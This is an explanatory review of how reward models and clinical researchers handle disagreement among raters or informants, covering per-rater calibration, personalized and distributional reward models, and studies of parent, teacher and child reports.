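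The method also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of raters. Some raters' unusual ratings reflect real differences, and shrinkage pulls the estimates for these raters toward everyone else's. Raj recommends checking whose predictions get worse when raters from underrepresented groups have given few ratings, because the method discounts their differences most.

The result held up on PluriHarms, a dataset of 15,000 harmfulness ratings by 100 people, where the error fell by 9.66 percent. Each of three reward models also showed gains on both datasets. But a further test, which trained different base models to score coherence, produced serious failures. Phi-3 improved by 42 percent, but the error rose by 171 percent for Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive.

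That test used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. The two failing models gave nearly the same score to every response, which makes a slope hard to estimate, so their failures are more a sign of a problem with the calculation than evidence about people. When the same models learned to score verbosity instead, the coherence results improved by more than 40 percent.

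### Why calibration cannot change a rater's choice

A line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. If the reward model scores A above B, a generous rater's line raises both scores and a cautious rater's line moves them closer together, but A still scores higher. Raj proves that the method therefore can't change which response it predicts a rater will prefer. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent both with and without the individual lines.

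Calibration can change the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which matters because reinforcement learning uses these sizes. In one test, training with uncorrected rewards broke down as the language model moved away from its starting point, but training with corrected rewards did not. However, calibration can't represent raters who rank the same two responses in opposite orders, as the practical and sympathetic raters do in the job-rejection example.

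Raj also relabelled PRISM's comparisons with the corrected scores and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on raters left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the calibration, because if both responses in a pair are corrected with the same rater's line, the labels are identical to those the uncorrected reward model would give.

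Most of the gain in predicting ratings on PRISM comes from learning that some people give higher ratings than others, which requires no knowledge of what they are rating. When Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses, adjusting the offsets for these differences still reduced the error. With the real scores, adjusting offsets alone improved predictions on PRISM by 7.46 percent, out of a total of 8.58 percent, and adjusting slopes alone improved them by 0.74 percent. Only the smaller gain from slopes depends on a working reward model. On PluriHarms, adjusting either one alone made predictions worse, but adjusting both improved them.

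### Demographic groups are a poor substitute

Two raters with the same background may still use the scale very differently, so fitting one line for each demographic group probably can't replace keeping individual records. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the raters' slopes and offsets on PRISM. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation.

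This result concerns how people use a rating scale. People with different political views could use the scale the same way and still disagree about a response on abortion, for instance. The result is therefore evidence against using demographic groups to correct for how generously people rate, but it doesn't show whether such groups help predict what people prefer.

### Whether learned vectors add anything

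Vectors can represent opposite tastes, so they should succeed where calibration can't. The strongest evidence against them comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026). The paper splits each rater's weights into a part shared by all raters and a personal part, so that removing the personal part shows what it contributed.

The personal parts of the model made no detectable difference to accuracy. The test on Community Alignment, a multi-country dataset of preferences, used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67 percent of choices correctly, compared with 64 percent for the reward model it started from. Removing every personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole improvement came from learning the shared preferences better. On PRISM,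 too, a rater's own vector predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen rater's vector did.

Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether their method could find personal preferences. With 60 simulated raters whose tastes were known and often opposite, a rater's own vector predicted their preferences about 40 percentage points more accurately than someone else's. They also planted opposite preferences in two groups of raters in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method can evidently detect strong differences with this amount of data, but it might still miss weaker ones or ones that its fixed representation of the responses doesn't capture. The study also used only one base reward model.

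In the same study, LoRe did worse than the reward model it started from. It clearly overfit, with 99.5 percent accuracy on its training comparisons but only 61 percent on new ones. LoRe's published accuracies had been much higher because of an error in preparing the data. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could use the brackets to identify the preferred response. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent.

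Other results also suggest that many personalized models make little use of what they learn about each user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared methods including PReF, LoRe and VPL on three recommendation datasets. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed the quality of the selected texts, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference text, by at most 0.0008.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. It contains pairs of responses to 2,830 questions from different users, in three subject areas. Both responses in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's own criteria. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked that response at most 75.94 percent of the time in any subject. It saw nothing about the user, so its score reflects how far personal criteria overlap with general ones. Among models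 trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a pooled Bradley-Terry model scored 58 to 61 percent, depending on the subject. VPL scored about 67 percent in two subjects but slightly less than the pooled model in the third. Personalized methods normally learn from several choices by the same person, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. The results are therefore a weak test of what these methods could do with a longer record of each person's choices.

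Together with Raj's results, the PRISM evidence suggests that raters differ measurably in how they use the rating scale, but that their individual tastes are much harder to detect.

### New raters, cost and privacy

Personal models help little when a rater has no record. With no ratings, Raj's method uses the population line. It does slightly worse than that line at around three ratings and better from five. Separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 ratings to match the population line. Eldagla and colleagues gave their model 5 to 50 comparisons from each of 60 new raters, and a personal vector never beat the shared one. With five comparisons, it was 1.2 percentage points less accurate.

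Researchers have proposed several ways to make better use of short records. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes, so that data from similar people can help predict a new user's preferences. Raj found that it reduced error on left-out PRISM conversations by 8.13 percent, compared with 5.88 percent for PEBS, though it needs more computing to score each response. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt from a few examples and tests it separately on familiar and new users. *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses that no user has judged and estimates which ones each user would prefer. This provides more training data, but the model could reinforce its own mistakes about a user's taste.

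The amount of computation depends on the design. PEBS stores two numbers per rater and does not change the reward model, and eight weights for each of 1,394 raters come to only about 11,000 numbers. Training a full reward model for each type of rater takes far more computation. Collecting the data may be the larger burden, because the developer needs many judgments from each rater and, to compare raters fairly, needs different raters to judge some of the same items. The type of judgment also matters. PEBS is built for continuous ratings, and on MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, it reduced the error by only 0.47 percent.

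Recording who rated what also creates a privacy risk. A long series of judgments about religion, politics or health could reveal a lot about a person, even if the developer replaces their name with a number. The developer could reduce this risk by storing less data. For example, the DPO correction by Shirali and colleagues requires only a record that the same person made two judgments, so a developer using it could delete every other link between that person's judgments.

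Developers may also be able to learn more from anonymous raters by asking them to choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated across a population, which pairwise choices can't do. The proof assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution.

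Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence about the options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People with strong preferences reach the threshold sooner, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. In the college example, the students who need the grant would tend to choose faster than those who mildly prefer not to read about it. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by its response time recovers the population's average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and chooses only once. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to choices without response times.

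The proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold. Otherwise, a cautious rater with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference. The basic model also leaves out the time it takes to read long responses. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Their real-world test used choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for people comparing chatbot responses, partly because the standard datasets don't record how long raters take to choose.

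## The case for treating disagreement as information

Reward models that describe each rater use disagreement to predict what that rater will choose next. Other researchers study what else the disagreement can reveal. A clinician may learn from the gap between a parent's and a teacher's reports where a child is struggling, and a developer may learn from a split vote that a prompt was ambiguous. In both fields, it is hard to show that a particular disagreement carries such information.

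### Three readings of a set of reports

Clinical researchers who hold this view usually rely on the Operations Triad Model, which De Los Reyes and colleagues call the dominant model for interpreting reports from several informants. The model describes three ways to interpret a set of reports. In converging operations, the reports support the same conclusion, as when a parent and an adolescent both report fewer symptoms after treatment. In diverging operations, they support different conclusions because the child behaves differently in the settings the informants see. In compensating operations, they differ because of a measurement flaw, such as random error or rater bias.

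The right way to handle the reports depends on how researchers interpret them. Averaging loses little information when reports converge, but it hides the main finding when they diverge. For compensating operations, *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* advises researchers to reconsider their statistical method if the reports are otherwise sound, and perhaps to exclude one group of informants if the reports are unsound.

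The reports alone can't show which of the last two readings is right, so De Los Reyes and colleagues treat each as a hypothesis that a study could refute. If a discrepancy reflects something real about a child, it should relate to an independent criterion, such as observed behavior, or to what happens to the child later.

One example is a study of adolescents in acute care. When parents reported severe internalizing problems at intake and the adolescents did not, staff were especially likely to use standing antipsychotic medication and locked-door seclusion. The disagreement predicted treatment, but staff may have known what the parents said, so the treatment can't be treated as an independent measure of how ill the adolescents were.

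### Why subtracting one report from another misleads

The obvious way to test whether a discrepancy predicts an outcome is to subtract the parent's score from the child's and correlate the result with the outcome. Laird and De Los Reyes (2013), in *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology*, showed why this fails. A regression on the difference looks like this:

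outcome = b₀ + b × (child − parent) + error

Multiplying out the bracket gives

outcome = b₀ + b × child − b × parent + error

The two reports now have equal and opposite effects, regardless of the data. If more rule-breaking reported by the child predicts more antisocial behavior, more rule-breaking reported by the parent has to predict less. That assumption is odd, because both people are describing the same child and their reports usually correlate positively.

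The correlation with a difference score also contains nothing new. If both reports have the same variance, it equals

(child's correlation with outcome − parent's correlation with outcome) / √(2 × (1 − correlation between the reports))

Laird and De Los Reyes had data from 218 mothers in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and their children, most of whom were 11 years old. Antisocial behavior correlated at .60 with the adolescents' reports of their own rule-breaking and at .25 with their mothers' reports, and the two reports correlated at .27 with each other. For the correlation between antisocial behavior and the difference between the standardized reports, the formula gives .35/√1.46, or .29, which is exactly what the researchers found. This correlation only reflects that one report was more closely related to the outcome than the other, so it isn't evidence that disagreement matters. The adolescents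 had also supplied the measure of antisocial behavior, which gave their reports an advantage in predicting it.

Squaring the difference ignores its direction but creates another problem. A mother and child who agree that the child never breaks rules have a squared difference of zero, and so do a mother and child who agree that the child constantly breaks them. The regression therefore has to predict the same outcome for both children.

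The alternative is polynomial regression, which Jeffrey Edwards had proposed in organizational psychology. With C for the child's report and P for the parent's, each measured from its average, the equation is

outcome = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃C² + b₄CP + b₅P² + error

The first two terms allow each report to have its own effect. The product term CP tests whether the meaning of one report depends on the other. Without the squared terms, a curved relationship with one report can look like an effect of the product. Both difference scores are special cases of this equation. The plain difference requires b₁ = −b₂ and sets the last three coefficients to zero, so researchers can impose those constraints and see whether the fit gets worse.

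Laird and De Los Reyes did this for reports on five topics (conflict, the mother's knowledge of the child's activities, her acceptance of the child, rule-breaking and puberty) and two outcomes, antisocial behavior and depression. The constraints made the fit significantly worse in 16 of 20 tests. In the other four, the fit did not worsen significantly, but only because none of the constrained coefficients differed significantly from zero. For conflict and antisocial behavior, both reports had significant positive effects, which a difference score rules out.

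Disagreement still mattered in some cases. Five of the 18 product terms (some of which multiplied one report by the square of the other) were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Depression was highest when adolescents reported a lot of rule-breaking and their mothers reported little. Antisocial behavior was highest when adolescents described advanced puberty and their mothers didn't, and also when both reported a lot of rule-breaking. Depression was lowest when both reported little conflict or a lot of acceptance.

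Adolescents' reports of conflict were more closely related to depression when their mothers reported little conflict. The coefficient for the adolescent's report was .261, and the coefficient for the product of the two reports was −.074, so the slope for the adolescent's report decreased as the mother's conflict score increased. When the mother's score was one standard deviation (1.28 points) below average, the slope was .261 + .074 × 1.28, or about .36. When her score was one standard deviation above average, the slope was about .17.

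Three of the five significant results concern agreement, and the adolescents reported both outcomes themselves, so the results give modest support to the idea that discrepancies predict problems. The argument against difference scores is much stronger because it is mostly algebraic. It would apply equally to a developer who subtracted patients' ratings of medical answers from physicians' ratings and used the difference to predict which answers cause complaints.

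### Predicting a spread of scores

In AI, researchers usually treat disagreement as information by having the reward model predict it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this purpose. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. Instead of one score, their model gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

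P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's. If both responses have a spread of 0.5, A wins 92 percent of the time. If A's spread is 3, it wins only 63 percent of the time. Training can therefore assign a wide spread to a response that often loses to weaker ones and beats stronger ones. This spread differs from ordinary statistical uncertainty, because more data from the same raters wouldn't remove it. A second version gives a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

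The researchers measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

The prompt and response explain a share r² of the variation in scores, and the remaining 1 − r² is due to hidden context.

A developer can also use the spread in scores to avoid responses that some raters might find terrible. Suppose response A has a mean score of 3 and a spread of 2, and response B has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5. A cautious developer would compare the scores that each response would exceed 99 percent of the time, calculated as μ − 2.33σ, where μ is the mean and σ is the spread. That score is about −1.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so the developer would choose B despite its lower mean.

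In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both uses on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the models' training data didn't include which instruction applied. The normal version had an r² of .53 when trained on both halves, compared with .89 for helpfulness labels alone and .77 for harmlessness labels alone, so the lower r² indicated that the labels were mixed.

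The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with raters about ordinary requests.

| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
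| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked by lower tail | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by lower tail | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from using the lower tail of the predicted spread. When the means were used instead, both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the single score. The experiment was also an easy case, because the hidden context was one large difference in instructions that the researchers already knew about.

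### What raters of AI responses disagree about

Real disagreements have more varied causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which the datasets' creators had released only in aggregate. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were contested.

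The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
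| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of claimed inability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

These shares are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, where their own labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of about .59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also inferred the causes from the text. Even so, errors in the responses account for a minority of the disagreements, and most of the rest involve things reasonable people differ about.

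Standard reward models were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its higher-scoring response an average 79 percent chance of winning when raters agreed and 80 percent when they were split. Training on every individual label instead lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, to 67 and 66 percent, but did not help distinguish them.

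Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread, like the earlier one from Siththaranjan and colleagues, but also learns from ties and the strength of preferences, which the earlier method ignored. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 points between two responses as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

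The researchers compared the models by how often each ranked a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing would score .50.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | .458 | .482 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread model | .549 | .573 |
| New mean-and-spread model | .615 | .582 |
| Model predicting the full range of 1-to-5 ratings | – | .648 |

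The new model detected disagreement while picking the preferred response about as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. But a score of .615 is still low, and a developer who relied on these flags would get many false alarms.

A language model acting as judge on MultiPref also failed to distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. It declared a winner in 74 percent of contested pairs and 73 percent of uncontested ones. When one response complied and the other refused, it favored the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A developer who chose a cautious policy would therefore lose points on questions where the raters were split.

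### Better estimates of the spread

A more basic difficulty is that raters' choices don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so this number could differ from prompt to prompt. Choices alone therefore can't show which prompts have the widest spread of opinion.

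They solve this by asking two further questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "good" a score above 2. If 84 percent of raters call a response acceptable and 50 percent call it good, its mean must be 2 and its spread 2. If 98 percent call it acceptable and 50 percent call it good, the mean is still 2 but the spread is about 1. Two thresholds are enough because there are only two unknowns, the mean and the spread. The fixed cutoffs in Zhang and colleagues' model play a similar role for the difference between two responses.

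Existing datasets rarely contain such answers, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or a language model. Training on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7 percent for Bradley-Terry to 80.4 percent, but slightly lowered it on the PPE-P benchmark, from 59.3 to 58.2 percent. The RewardBench gain may come partly from information about quality in DeepSeek's labels, which the Bradley-Terry model never received. Labels from a single AI judge also don't measure how much people disagree, so the method still needs to be tested with several human answers per response.

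A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it poorly describes raters who split into two opposed groups. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24 percent of responses in HelpSteer2 had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

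Separate clusters became more common as raters disagreed more. The model produced them for 63 percent of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38 percent of those on which raters differed by at most one point. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a related weakness in models trained to predict disagreement. These models ranked items in roughly the right order, but their predictions bunched in the middle, so they understated the difference between items with little disagreement and items with a lot.

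Wang and colleagues also tested whether the spread improves decisions. With the 30 percent of helpfulness comparisons that had the least certain predictions excluded, the model's accuracy rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. One could also exclude pairs that an ordinary reward model scores closely, so some of this gain may not require a spread. When no comparisons were excluded, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. For now, the predicted spread seems more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for choosing the better response.

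### Stating the missing context

Other work tries to supply the hidden context. A context-conditioned preference model takes as input the prompt, the two responses, and a description of what the user wants. In the job-rejection example, the description might be "this user wants practical steps" or "this user wants emotional support". The model can then score a different response higher in each case, and much of the spread disappears because the model now has the context that caused it. Unlike a rater's personal vector, a description can also work for a user who has never rated anything.

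Describing a user's values or preferred style to a reward model can help considerably when the description is right. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of six reward models, adding such a description improved accuracy by 12.11 percent overall. The test gave the models the relevant facts about each user, but a developer would first have to discover which facts matter.

Some models instead infer the context from examples of earlier choices, with no retraining for each user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this for different types of people. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also predicts a range of values for the chance that A is preferred. The width of the range shows whether an estimate of 50 percent reflects good evidence of an even split (a narrow range) or too little evidence (a wide one).

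Models don't always use the examples they receive. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) added an instruction to pay attention to which earlier responses the user had chosen and rejected, and found no consistent improvement. The language model tested had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### What to do with a contested item

A developer can give less weight in training to comparisons that raters disagree on, as Huang and colleagues do, but the cause of the disagreement may suggest a better response. If raters split over length or format, the developer can rewrite the instructions to say what the product needs, then have new raters judge a sample. If the disagreement shrinks, the old instructions were probably the cause. If raters who understand the new instructions still disagree, their preferences differ, and the developer has to resolve that difference.

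Disagreements over factual errors call for expert raters, since a physician can settle whether a dose is wrong when ten more crowd workers may not. A talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, described a system that balances performance and cost by sending some comparisons to people and others to AI annotators. Contested comparisons seem poorly suited to AI annotators because AI judges so readily pick a winner.

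When a prompt is ambiguous, the best response may be a question. A chatbot could ask the rejected job applicant whether they would like advice or just want to talk. A model trained to do this may score worse in automated tests. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that covered several interpretations. The researchers also searched WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, for its most divisive prompts. Among the ambiguous ones, a model had asked for clarification in six cases and lost five. Developers who want this behavior would have to change the evaluation as well as the training, perhaps by scoring contested prompts separately.

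### Conflict or carelessness

This case depends on the disagreement being meaningful, and a spread of scores doesn't show that. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately define hidden context to include noisy and irrational choices as well as differences in values. Suppose four raters score a response 20, 20, 80 and 80. They may hold two different views, or they may all be guessing, and a model trained on those scores would learn the same spread either way.

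Raters guess often enough to matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One rater scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 57 percent the rater had no real preference, and that in 32 percent the rater had made one up based on what seemed important at the time. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled preference. Because the researchers selected inconsistent ratings, these percentages don't describe ratings in general.

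Small changes in wording had similar effects. In PluriHarms, raters scored pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 17 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Discarding inconsistent raters is risky. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, because consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. They read this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But the scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Raters can also look unreliable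 because they have judged few comparisons. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few.

A better test is to have raters judge the same items again, as Saravanan and colleagues do to measure how much disagreement persists. The disagreement is stable if the four raters repeat their scores of 20, 20, 80 and 80, but not if they swap sides. Rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the responses can expose other kinds of instability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, which keeps the cost down. None of these tests will catch a rater who consistently misreads the question, so the developer also has to ask raters what they thought it meant.

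## Do clinical disagreements reflect different behavior or biased reporting?

A mother who calls her son defiant in March and again in April has given a stable report, but not necessarily an accurate one. He may defy only her, or she may see defiance where other people wouldn't.

When a mother with low mood and another rater disagree about her son's behavior, situational specificity, which a 1987 meta-analysis made prominent, would explain the disagreement by real differences in how he behaves with different people. The depression-distortion hypothesis would instead say that her low mood biases her report.

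### What each theory predicts

If situational specificity is right, an independent observer should find that a child whom only the mother finds disruptive misbehaves mainly with her, and that a child whom only the teacher finds disruptive misbehaves mainly with adults other than the mother. If depression-distortion is right, a mother should report more disruptive behavior than the observer sees, and the gap should be larger the more depressed she is.

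Both theories are compatible with depressed mothers reporting more problems in their children. The children may really have more problems because of shared genes or strain at home, or a difficult child may contribute to the mother's depression. Richters and Pellegrini (1989) pointed out in *Depressed mothers' judgments about their children* that the evidence for distortion at the time was little more than this correlation, which would also appear if the mothers' reports were accurate.

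Comparing the mother with a teacher helps less than one might expect. Suppose that

mother's report = behavior at home + b × mother's depression + error

teacher's report = behavior at school + error

where b is the strength of the bias. Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = (behavior at home − behavior at school) + b × mother's depression + error

If a mother's depression makes her child harder to manage at home but not at school, the first term grows with her depression, and the gap between the mother's and teacher's reports widens even if b is zero. To separate the two terms, researchers have to measure how the child behaves with the mother without relying on her account.

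### Preschoolers with their mothers and with an examiner

De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues (2009), in *Linking Informant Discrepancies to Observed Variations in Young Children’s Disruptive Behavior*, did this with 327 children aged 3 to 5 from low-income families, about 39 percent of them from clinics for disruptive behavior. Each child spent 50 minutes in a laboratory on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior, such as frustrating games and requests to comply. The child worked first with the mother, then with an examiner who joined in, and then with the same examiner, who was now "busy". The examiner stood in for a teacher because both are adults outside the family whom the child had met only recently. Coders who didn't know which children had behavior problems scored anger and defiance in each part.

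Mothers described the child's symptoms in an interview, and teachers filled in a checklist. The researchers counted a child as disruptive according to an informant if that informant reported at least three symptoms. Among the 288 children with complete data, 88 were disruptive according to their mothers and 60 according to their teachers, but only 24 according to both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 18.

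The researchers then sorted the children by their laboratory behavior, using latent class analysis, a method that groups cases with similar patterns. It produced four groups:

| Disruptive in the laboratory | Flagged by neither | Mother only | Teacher only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nobody | 91 | 24 | 13 | 6 | 134 |
| With the mother only | 45 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 86 |
| With the examiner only | 24 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
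| With both | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 164 | 64 | 36 | 24 | 288 |

The main analysis compared each disruptive group with the children who were disruptive with nobody. The odds of a mother-only flag rather than no flag were 26 to 45 among children disruptive only with the mother and 24 to 91 among children disruptive with nobody, an odds ratio of 2.19 (95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 4.24). The corresponding odds ratio for teacher-only flags was 1.40, which was not significant.

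Children disruptive only with the examiner showed the opposite pattern, with an odds ratio of 2.62 (1.00 to 6.86) for a teacher-only flag and 1.10 for a mother-only flag. Children disruptive with both adults had 26.5 times the odds of being flagged by both informants, but that group had only 23 children and the interval was wide (6 to 117).

Some of this could reflect severity, since someone will flag a child who misbehaves a lot. A narrower check covers only the 51 children who were disruptive with just one kind of adult and had just one flag. The teacher gave that flag for 9 of the 35 who were disruptive only with the mother (26 percent) and for 9 of the 16 who were disruptive only with the examiner (56 percent). Situational specificity predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few children it could be due to chance.

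De Los Reyes and colleagues tested two rival explanations, impairment and harsh parenting, and rejected both. The impairment test covered only 106 children, too few to rule out a modest effect. Accounting for observed parenting moved only two children to a different group, but that doesn't show whether parenting affected the reports. Even if harsh discipline made a child defy the mother, her report of defiance would still be accurate. Neither test examined the mother's mood, which would have been more relevant to the depression-distortion hypothesis.

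The laboratory patterns also changed quickly. Of 88 children who had been disruptive only with the mother and returned a year later, 11 still fit that pattern and 73 were no longer disruptive with anyone. So a disagreement between informants can accurately reflect a child's behavior when they report it but be out of date a year later.

### Two tasks that make adolescents anxious

In *Differences in Parent and Child Report*, Bowers, Reider and colleagues (2020) studied disagreement about social anxiety, which is harder to see than a tantrum. In their study, 360 adolescents (average age 13) and their parents filled in a standard questionnaire about the adolescent's anxiety. A selected group of the adolescents then gave a speech and had a "Get to Know You" conversation with unfamiliar peers, while the researchers recorded signs of anxiety.

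The parents' reports better predicted signs of anxiety during the speech, and the adolescents' own reports better predicted them during the conversation. A general bias doesn't easily explain this result. If parents exaggerated or overlooked anxiety in every situation, their reports should have been worse than the adolescents' in both tasks.

The result doesn't fit a simple contrast between home and school either, because neither task took place in the family. One possible explanation is that parents have seen their children perform in public but rarely see them talk to strangers their own age. Bowers and colleagues also estimated a latent score from both reports, and it predicted signs of anxiety in both tasks. A shared score can therefore be useful even when the two informants know different things.

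### Reports from depressed mothers

The evidence for bias comes mostly from comparisons between depressed mothers and other informants. In *Effect of Maternal Depression on Maternal Ratings of Child Behavior*, Fergusson, Lynskey and Horwood (1993) used reports from mothers, teachers and children on conduct and attention problems in a group of 12- and 13-year-olds in New Zealand. They fitted models that separated the children's behavior from errors in the mothers' reports. Mothers who were more depressed tended to exaggerate their children's problems, and the correlations between depression and error were small to moderate. Their children also had slightly more problems after the models allowed for exaggeration, so biased reporting and real differences in behavior both contributed to these mothers' higher ratings.

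Without independent observation, however, such models can count a mother's accurate reports as error when they reflect something only she knows, and the problem is worse with fewer informants. *Influence of Maternal Depressive Symptoms on Ratings of Childhood Behavior*, a population study that followed 1,151 children from 1983 to 1987, built its criterion from mothers' and teachers' ratings, adding the children's own ratings only from age 12. For younger children, the only ratings to compare with the mother's came from a teacher who never saw the child at home.

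Comparing the mother's report with the child's avoids part of this difficulty, because the child knows what happens at home. In *Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation Between Maternal Depressive Symptoms and Children’s Mental Health Problems?*, mothers with more depressive symptoms reported more internalizing and externalizing problems in their children, but the children didn't report more depressive symptoms. The researchers thought this supported the view that depression distorts mothers' reports. However, the children reported only on depressive symptoms, while the mothers also described aggression and rule-breaking, so their reports aren't fully comparable.

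Mothers and their children may also disagree about events. In *Differential Reporting of Adolescent Stress as a Function of Maternal Depression History*, Daryanani, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) found that mothers who had ever had major depression were more likely than other mothers to report more stress in their adolescents' lives than the adolescents did. This is consistent with bias, but a history of depression doesn't show that a mother was depressed when she answered. If low mood causes the distortion, a mother who has recovered should report much as other mothers do, unless the illness has left a lasting effect.

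Shared genes complicate all these comparisons, because a parent can pass on a tendency toward depression. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception of emotional and behavioral problems of their internationally adopted children* avoided this problem by studying 222 adopted children in Finland, aged 9 to 12. The gap between mothers' and children's reports still varied with the mother's depressive symptoms, so inherited risk can't be the whole explanation. Adoption doesn't rule out other explanations, since a depressed mother can affect an adopted child's behavior and a troubled child can make an adoptive mother depressed.

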